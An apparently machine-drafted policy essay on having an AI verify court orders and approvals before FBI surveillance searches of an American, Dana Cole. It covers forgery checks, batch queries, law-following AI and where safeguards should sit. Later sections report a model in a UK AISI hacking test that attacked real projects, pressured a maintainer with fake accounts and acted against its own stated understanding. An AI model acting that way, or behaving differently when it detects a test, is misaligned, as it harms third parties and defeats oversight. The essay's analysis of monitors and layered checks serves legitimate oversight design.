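If the agent wants emails from Cole's own account, the FBI needs an individual order, because she is American. The AI finds one that a judge signed on October 5 and that expires on January 3. It matches the court's copy and lists Cole's personal email address. The agent has also entered her business email address, which isn't on the order. Unless the order lets the FBI add accounts, the AI should go ahead with the personal address and refuse the business one.

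The agent wants emails from September, before the judge signed the order. The order might cover only new messages, or it might also cover those already in the account, so the AI has to read its terms. The other checks in this version are mostly look-ups, because a judge has already made the hard decision about Cole. If the FBI didn't tell the judge that Cole herself had reported the trader to customs, the AI couldn't learn that from the order.

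If the agent wants to search Section 702 data instead, there is no ruling on Cole to confirm, because no judge has considered Cole. The AI has to confirm both the court's approval of the programme, which lasts until March 17, 2027, and an FBI lawyer's approval of this search. It should report the two separately so that nobody mistakes one for the other. It should get the approval form from the lawyer's own account and not accept a name the agent types in. It also has to check the date of the lawyer's approval, because FBI approvals lapse after 180 days at most.

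Cole's email address doesn't show that she is American. The FBI's procedures provide a presumption for cases where nobody knows a person's status, but the AI can find Cole's status in the case file. Suppose the file also shows that she is treasurer of her county's Republican or Democratic party. If that makes her "prominent" in a political organization, the FBI's Deputy Director must approve the search. The AI can look up her position, but a lawyer should decide whether it makes her prominent.

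Next the AI opens the clerk's statement and checks that it matches what the agent wrote. The purpose of the search is to learn about missile parts, which is foreign intelligence. The lawyer decides whether one clerk's account is enough. The AI then copies Cole's address and any limits, such as searching only the trader's case, directly from the approved form.

In the batch version, the agent uploads 50 phone numbers and asks the same question about all of them. Cole's number and 47 others came from the trader's phone. The last two belong to customers of Cole's with no known link to the trader. Under the FBI's guidance, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board describes it, every search in a batch has to meet the query standard independently. The AI looks for a reason to search each number, finds none for the two customers, and leaves them out. Including them would have made all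 50 searches violations.

The AI can't sort the rest by country code alone, because an American living in Istanbul may have a Turkish number. Being in the trader's phone doesn't prove much either, since the phone probably also holds numbers like his dentist's. A lawyer has to decide whether contact with this trader is enough reason to search. The lawyer should see the final list and settings as the AI will run them. The Justice Department told the Board that recent violations in batch searches generally happened because the lawyer and the user had misunderstood each other about the design of the search.

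### Telling a real order from a forgery

Phone companies have had to check for authorization since 1994. The U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* requires a carrier to ensure that interception on its switching premises starts only with "a court order or other lawful authorization" and the "affirmative intervention" of one of its own employees. The police therefore can't switch on a wiretap there by themselves.

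An AI that the FBI ran itself would not provide that second protection. When an agent searches messages the FBI already has, no outside company is involved, so the same agency makes the request, checks it and carries it out.

Employees at outside companies can also be fooled. *WarrInt* (Ukani, Greer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verizon gave a woman's address to her stalker after receiving a forged search warrant in September 2023. Online sellers have offered to impersonate police officers for $100 to $250. Forging an order can be easy. Criminals have copied a judge's signature from a scan of a real order and pasted it into a fake one, according to *The Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act* (2021), from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

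A company usually can't ask the court whether an order is real, because most criminal search warrants are secret at first and court clerks may not discuss them. A digital signature could show that a file hasn't changed since the court signed it, but clerks often add a case number or stamp after the judge signs, and staff print and scan the documents. Either step can break an ordinary digital signature.

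Ukani and colleagues built a prototype that handles this. After the clerk finishes, the software reads the words on each page, signs a record of them and prints that record as a page of barcodes. The company's software compares the barcodes with the document it received and highlights any differences. In tests with altered documents, it missed 3 of 640 changed names or account details, but it caught the same change elsewhere in each of those documents. It also flagged about two harmless differences per scanned page, so a person still has to decide which differences matter. The researchers did not try to catch officers who give a judge false facts, because the resulting order is genuine.

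Confirming an order should be easier with the FISC, which is one court with eleven judges, than in the criminal system, where 94 federal districts each handle documents in their own way. The FISC could sign its orders digitally and let agencies' systems look them up on a classified network. For an AI inside the FBI, a colleague who alters a copy is a greater risk than an outside forger, so the AI should get the order from the court, not from the agent. It should also check the court's current records each time, because a signature on an old file doesn't show whether the judge has since changed or cancelled the order.

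Congress has considered requiring digital signatures on court orders. The U.S. Senate's *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* (2021) would have covered many kinds of orders addressed to outsiders such as phone companies, including FISA orders. Starting six years after officials set the technical standards, federal courts would have had to sign these orders digitally, and anyone could have ignored an unsigned one without being punished. ProPublica's *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* (2021) lists no action after the bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day senators introduced it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

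The bill would have helped less with Section 702, because an email provider there acts on a directive from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, which no judge signs. An AI checking a directive would need both those officials' signatures and the court's approval of the certification behind it.

The bill also allowed for failures of a court's signing system. The Attorney General could certify that an order was authentic and have it delivered in person. The company would check a public list to confirm that the system was down, and the government would deliver a signed copy once the system was working again. A rule for AI needs a similar exception, or staff will be tempted to turn the check off during the first serious outage. But this exception relies on the Attorney General's word, as the telegraph companies did for decades after the war, so it should expire within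 days unless the signed order arrives.

### When a summary becomes a search

The AI must first determine whether an action needs authorization, which is harder when the AI itself reads the messages. A query is defined as using a search term, which can be a keyword or an identifier such as an email address. The definition covers searches of messages' contents and of information about them, such as who wrote to whom, but it doesn't seem to cover reading messages one by one.

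Suppose the agent has properly searched for the trader and found 400 messages. The agent could now ask an AI to:

- translate them
- summarize them
- rank them by how useful they are to the missile investigation
- list every American the trader writes to and what each one wants

None of these instructions contains Cole's name, but the last one would produce a short file on her. Ranking might put her email at the top, and even a plain summary might mention her.

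The Justice Department decided that the participants filter ran new queries rather than sorting old results. This distinction is less clear with an AI. An AI that requests Cole's messages from the database has run a query, but one that loads all 400 messages and then picks out hers may only have sorted them, even though the agent receives the same file on Cole. Whether the rules apply shouldn't depend on how a programmer built the tool.

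Requiring the full check whenever the AI touches unminimized data would also cover chores that protect privacy or do no harm. In one set of reviews, for example, the Justice Department counted 43 searches by a single FBI employee as violations because their purpose was to find spam. In September 2024 the court approved an exception for searches that only find and mark spam. A rule that covered all access would need many more exceptions, for tasks such as translation, indexing and deleting old data.

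Limiting the check to queries as the FBI now defines them would be simpler, but it would leave out the list of Americans. That omission would matter more with an AI, which will read all 400 messages in seconds, than with a human agent, who may never get to Cole's.

A better trigger would depend on what the agent receives. Every time the AI opens the data, it should confirm that the agent has permission to use it and that the court's approval is still in force, and record what it did. The full check should apply when an instruction or its result singles out an American, whether by name, by description or by collecting that person's messages. The AI could still tell the agent that the trader is discussing pumps with someone in Ohio, but it would withhold Cole's name and a summary of her messages until the agent had a written reason and a lawyer's approval.

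Agents could have found Cole by reading the messages themselves, and they might object to the rule for that reason. If it is too strict, they may go back to reading by hand. But hiding the name at first is only a small burden on an agent who has a good reason to learn it. The drafters would also need to read the court's secret ruling of March 2026 on filtering tools.

### Which past failures the check would have stopped

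The table compares an AI that only looks for a valid order with one that asks all seven questions.

| Failure | Stopped by finding a valid order? | Stopped by the full check? |
|---|---|---|
| False or missing facts in the Carter Page applications | No | No. Someone would have had to compare the applications with all the relevant files before the judge ruled |
| Searches that included Section 702 data unless the user opted out | No | Mostly. The AI would have asked for a foreign intelligence reason before including the data |
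| Batch jobs, such as the search for 19,000 campaign donors | No | Mostly, if each name needed its own evidence |
| Searches that needed a court order under Section 702(f)(2), which the FBI never sought | No, if the AI accepted the order for the whole programme | Sometimes. The AI would have had to recognize a crime-only search that the user had labeled as something else |
| The participants filter | No | Yes, if the check covered every tool that could reach the data |
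| A lawyer's approval that an agent entered falsely | No | Yes, if the approval had to come from the lawyer's own account |

The last row concerns a software weakness. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General doesn't describe any case of an agent making up an approval.

The full check would have worked best on the kinds of mistakes the FBI makes now. Of the 127 violations the Justice Department found in the year after RISAA, 106 (83%) were typing errors, searches broader than the lawyer had approved, or searches without the necessary approval. Software that compared each search with its approval form could have caught all of these without judging anyone's reasons. The other 21 were searches with too few supporting facts or an inadequate written explanation.

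In one of the worst cases from earlier years, the FBI searched Section 702 data for about 16,000 people in August 2019 and later insisted that every search was proper. An AI trained on the FBI's view of the rules at that time would probably have agreed. The full check therefore also depends on whose reading of the query standard the AI applies.

### When searching costs almost nothing

The current rules are designed for searches done by people. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people at the FBI searched Section 702 data in the year after RISAA. The Justice Department reviewed about 9,089 searches for Americans from that year. That averages roughly four to six per person, whereas an AI could run the whole total in an afternoon.

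Suppose the FBI asked an AI to look into the Americans in contact with each of its foreign targets. The FBI receives data on about 3% of the 350,000 targets, or some 10,500. If each had five American contacts, the AI would propose 52,500 searches, seven times the number of American search terms the FBI used in 2025. If lawyers spent ten minutes reviewing each search, they would need 8,750 hours, a year's work for about five people. The FBI could afford that, so requiring lawyers' approval wouldn't be enough to keep the number of searches down.

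Having to write a reason for each search would discourage the FBI even less, because an AI could write a different, plausible reason for each of 19,000 campaign donors. The rule should therefore require each reason to cite a specific record about that person that the lawyer can open, not just a list of donors that includes them.

An approval can last 180 days, and an AI could use it to search for Cole every morning. It would then follow her correspondence with the trader for six months, twice as long as the FBI can use an individual order for an American before going back to a judge. The approval should state how many times the AI may run the search, and a standing daily search should need stronger reasons than a single one.

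A single analyst's misunderstanding of a rule once more than tripled the FBI's error rate. An AI that misunderstood the same rule would make the mistake in every office at once. The FBI should test each new version of the AI on past searches whose correct answers it knows, and lawyers should review a random sample of the searches the AI allows.

The AI might also refuse proper searches. Suppose it had checked the 9,089 searches, caught all 127 violations and wrongly stopped 5% of the proper ones, or about 448. Nearly four out of five refusals would have been mistakes, and agents would soon learn to ignore the AI. This is a strong reason to let it refuse only when a look-up fails and to send the harder questions to a lawyer.

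### "Court order" or "lawful authority"

Requiring an AI to confirm a "court order" before a Section 702 search would block lawful searches if the order must be about the person being searched for, but it would allow unlawful ones if any FISC order is enough.

Requiring an AI to confirm "lawful authority" would avoid blocking legal searches, and the law for phone companies uses similar words. But a carrier's employee can ask the company's lawyers whether an unfamiliar document is sufficient, while an AI run by the government could ask only the government's lawyers.

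A short list would be safer than either phrase. The rule could tell the AI to act only if it has confirmed one of the following:

1. An individual FISC order that covers the person, the account and the dates.
2. For collection under Section 702, a certification that the court has approved and that is still in force, together with the analyst's written reasons for choosing the target.
3. For a search of Section 702 data, the court's approval of the programme and every internal approval and written reason that the search requires.
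4. An emergency authorization that the law allows, from an official with the power to give it, until the legal deadline for going to the court.

The fourth item needs a time limit. If the government begins Section 702 collection in an emergency and the AI finds no certification filed within the seven days allowed, the AI should stop collecting. The third item needs an exception for searches that respond to threats to life. The AI should let these searches run, record the reason and alert a lawyer immediately.

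The drafters would have to update the list of accepted authorities whenever the law changed. But a fixed list prevents the AI from accepting a new kind of authority, such as an executive order, just because an official calls it lawful.

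## Who controls the check and whether the AI would keep to it

A list of accepted authorities protects Dana Cole only if nobody in government can quietly rewrite it and the AI actually follows it.

### The people surveillance has needed

Large-scale surveillance takes a lot of staff, and some refuse to take part while others go to the press. The CIA pulled out of the NSA's drug monitoring in the early 1970s, and Edward Snowden leaked the phone records programme in 2013. If an AI ran the FBI's searches of Section 702 data, a few officials could direct it, and hardly anyone else would know whom it was looking for.

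*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) concerns a much worse version of this problem. Anyone trying to seize power has so far needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI that does whatever its operator wants could replace them. Tom Davidson discussed the paper in a podcast interview (AXRP, *46*, 2025).

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls a system an "AI henchman" if it obeys the law only when breaking it would cause trouble for its boss. Human officials also have to worry about themselves, because they can go to prison or be sued, though federal officers often have immunity. In secret surveillance even the boss has little to fear, because Cole will probably never find out that someone searched for her. A henchman would therefore have almost no reason to hold back.

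The article proposes that the law require AI agents in government to refuse illegal instructions, and that officials have to show that an agent does so before they deploy it. The idea draws on the ordinary law of agency, which, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, assumes that people who act for someone else still have their own duty to obey the law. A law-following AI could take some legal risks and wouldn't have to obey every minor law perfectly. A follow-up with 32 authors, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), calls it a "plausibly desirable" form of AI. A warrant-checking AI is a narrower version that would be easier to test, since most of its refusals would come from failed look-ups.

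The history of surveillance suggests that people's ability to refuse is a real but weak check, since most people went along. The NSA did the monitoring that the narcotics bureau thought it couldn't legally do, the telegraph companies handed over telegrams for 30 years, and the FBI ran its 2017 vetting searches against the advice of its own lawyers.

A warrant-checking AI would not have refused to run the phone records programme that Snowden disclosed, because the FISC had approved it. It could replace the official who refuses an illegal instruction, but not the one who thinks a court-approved programme is wrong and tells the public. Developers could try to build an AI that acts on its own moral views, but then a system that nobody elected would be setting surveillance policy. Making sure that enough people, such as auditors and congressional staff, can see what the AI is doing and object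 to it would be safer.

Another option is to keep AI out of this work. *Law-Following AI* is sceptical of broad bans, partly because AI could make government more efficient and partly because foreign rivals will use it. The efficiency argument applies well to translating foreigners' messages but is weak for the FBI's searches about Americans, which are now few enough for staff to run by hand.

### When the agency interprets the law

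The agency that wants the search also supplies the facts, and its lawyers help write and interpret the rules. An AI that relied on the FBI for legal advice would have run the August 2019 search for information about roughly 16,000 people and logged it as fully compliant.

Better legal reasoning wouldn't solve this. *Law-Following AI* cites a test in which GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82% of the time, and today's models are much more capable. But a model that reasons well from the FBI's interpretation of the query standard will still reach the FBI's answer.

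False facts are at least as hard to deal with. In an example from the same article, a prison warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The pharmacist hasn't knowingly done anything wrong. A law-following AI in the pharmacist's job would make the same mistake unless it could check with the doctor.

Drafters could reduce the agency's control over interpretation by requiring the AI to follow the FISC's rulings where they differ from the FBI's guidance. When the FBI and NSD disagree, the AI would have to stop, and the system would send both positions to the court. In 2021 NSD planned to leave the FBI's disagreements out of its violation reports, and an automatic report would have included them. These rules wouldn't protect Cole from a false tip, but if the agent has to cite a specific record, an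 auditor can check it.

Another objection is that the AI could make a weak court look stronger than it is. Some commentators once took the four approvals of the Carter Page applications as a sign of the FBI's honesty. "Confirmed by AI" could sound like a fifth independent approval, even though the AI would only be repeating a judge's decision.

The wording of the AI's reports can limit this problem. For each search, the AI should state whether a judge ruled on the person, approved only the programme, or had no role. The government could publish the totals every year. For 2025, they would have shown that judges ruled on none or almost none of the FBI's individual searches about Americans, because the law required no such ruling. Publishing that figure would make it hard to present the AI's confirmations as judicial approval.

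### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A check for required court orders also would not stop surveillance that needs no order. This gap was central to a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

In January 2026 the Department of War asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. National security agencies were already using Anthropic's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis and other work. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and on February 26 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to add them. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department would deal only with companies that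 accepted "any lawful use". It had also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove its safeguards.

Zeale reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department had no interest in it and only wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes". The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was ordering the supply-chain designation (Anthropic, *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, 2026), and Anthropic sued.

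Amodei argued that a separate ban on mass surveillance is needed even if the practice is already illegal, because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of someone's life. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, asked a federal appeals court to accept a brief on how much data agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about law in general, that an action that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful at an AI's speed and scale.

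For example, an agent could ask an AI to use a broker's location data to work out where Cole has driven since September. Under the law as Amodei describes it, a warrant-checking AI would find that the agent needs no court order and would do the work. Congress could require an order for such searches, and the AI could then enforce that rule. Until then, the only limits come from agency policy and contracts like Anthropic's.

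Contract limits have a drawback, since a company's managers shouldn't decide what surveillance the country needs. Amodei accepted that the department makes the military decisions and may choose another supplier. The department signed an agreement with OpenAI within days.

### The surveillance terms in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main terms, which allow the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other listed authorities and not involve "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

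Critics thought this too vague, and on March 2 OpenAI published stronger language, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department also agreed that this rules out deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data, which addresses Amodei's main concern, at least in writing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's handling of the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

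The contract probably wouldn't affect a search for Cole. The FBI is part of the Justice Department, which isn't a party to the contract. The Defense Department affirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new contract. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI says whether any model has searched Section 702 data.

The wording still matters because later contracts may copy it. Tech Policy Press asked how a ban on "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance would apply to incidental collection. The NSA got Cole's email while targeting the trader in Istanbul. If an AI then summarized all of the trader's messages, including hers, the agency could argue that it hadn't intentionally monitored anyone in the United States. Its director made a similar defence of the watch lists in 1973. A clearer term would restrict what the AI may reveal about an identifiable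 American, whatever the user intended.

OpenAI also says that its contract requires the department to follow surveillance law as it stands today, even if the law later changes. The published clauses don't make this clear, because they cite the surveillance statutes without specifying which version applies. A clause on autonomous weapons, by contrast, includes the date of the directive it cites.

To enforce the terms, OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software, and its security-cleared staff work with the government. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. But The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled public statements raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. Even a determined company would have trouble judging individual searches, because it wouldn't normally see the FBI's case file or know whether the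 shipping clerk's tip was real.

The companies' published instructions for their models are more general. According to *Law-Following AI*, OpenAI's Model Spec told models to "comply with applicable laws", and Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude asked it to prefer responses less associated with illegal activity. Neither passage covers how a model should confirm a court order or what it should do if an official only claims to have one. *Law-Following AI* also found it unclear how well models followed these instructions. OpenAI later reorganized the Model Spec, in October 2026.

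### A model that gave the right answer and attacked anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and ran the test without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

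In 9 of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

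AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compares what the model did during the task with its answers to direct questions about what the task allowed. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its reasoning often treated the targets as part of the simulation, with invalid justifications. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

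An agency therefore has to test what a warrant-checking AI does during investigations, because quizzing it on the law can't establish that it's safe. The AI might correctly answer that the order on Cole doesn't cover her business email account, then search the account anyway halfway through a long investigation.

The 21% figure doesn't predict how often an AI would run illegal searches, because AISI was testing hacking and the FBI wouldn't have to give its AI open internet access. But it would be unwise to assume that a model's actions differ from its answers only in hacking tests.

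A newer model can behave worse than the one it replaces. In September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. An agency should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

To test directly whether the AI searches only with authorization, the FBI could fill a copy of its search system with invented people and give the AI ordinary investigations lasting several hours. Some searches would have valid approvals. Others would have an expired approval, an approval for a different person, or only a message from a senior official saying the paperwork was done. Testers would count the unauthorized searches the AI ran and the proper ones it refused. The test should look as much like normal work as possible, since a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

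The acceptable error rate depends on who starts the searches. In the year after RISAA, approval forms could have revealed 106 violations. An AI that missed 5% of those would have let about five through. If an AI instead started its own searches on the targets' American contacts, and 1% of 52,500 searches lacked authorization, there would be 525 violations.

### Where to put the check

UK AISI wrote in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Search systems need the same protection, so the AI shouldn't be the only thing that can stop an agent from reading Cole's messages.

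| Where the check sits | What it does best | Main weakness | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | Notices when a summary or list singles out an American | The model may know the rule and still break it | The developer, or an agency that controls the model |
| In the developer's safety software | Blocks some uses even if the model would allow them | The developer can't see the case file and depends on the customer for revenue | The developer, perhaps under pressure |
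| In the database | Refuses any request that has no valid approval | It can't tell what the AI does with messages it has properly received | The agency |
| With an outside body | Stops the agency from approving its own requests | It adds delay and needs cleared staff | Congress, or whoever controls the body |

The basic refusal is best built into the database. If the AI requests messages from Cole's business account and no approval covers the request, the database returns nothing, whatever the AI's reasoning. The NSA's gate on its phone records worked this way in 2009, but the gate covered only one route to the data. A new gate would have to cover every route, including the AI's own tools.

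The model is still useful for catching what the gate can't detect. After the database releases the trader's 400 messages, only something that reads them can recognize that an agent's instruction would produce a file on Cole. A second AI from a different developer could review the first one's work, though AISI's results across several companies suggest that the two might share some faults.

The developer is better placed to enforce broad limits, such as a ban on tracking Americans with purchased data, than to judge individual searches. Anthropic has said that no private company should be involved in the military's operational decisions. Deciding whether a clerk's tip justifies searching for Cole would come close to making such a decision.

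An outside body could control the permissions. Suppose an FBI lawyer approves a search for Cole. A server run by the FISC's staff then checks that the court's approval of the programme is in force, that the lawyer has authority to approve searches, and that the search terms match the form. If all three are true, it issues a permission for one search, and the database won't run the search without it. This could take seconds. If Congress later required a warrant, a judge would issue the permission instead, and the rest of the system could stay the same. Urgent searches could get a temporary permission, which the court's staff would review afterwards.

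The law on phone wiretaps already separates these roles by requiring a carrier's employee to step in. But an outside body needs enough staff to read the logs and question what looks wrong, and several bodies that oversee FBI searches have lost people since 2025.

Adding checks helps only if they don't all fail together. If the AI and the database gate each miss 5% of unauthorized searches, and their errors are unrelated, only 0.25% will get past both. But if both rely on the same approval form, a false form will get past both every time. The signatures on the Page applications had this weakness. Auditors would therefore still need to compare a sample of searches with the case files.

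Pressure to remove a safeguard will fall on whoever controls it, as Anthropic found. If the FBI controlled every part of the check, the director could weaken it with an instruction few people would see. Congress could require the FBI to submit any change to the FISC before it takes effect, with a copy to the intelligence and judiciary committees. The database could also send its logs directly to the outside server, which would stop issuing permissions if the logs stopped arriving.
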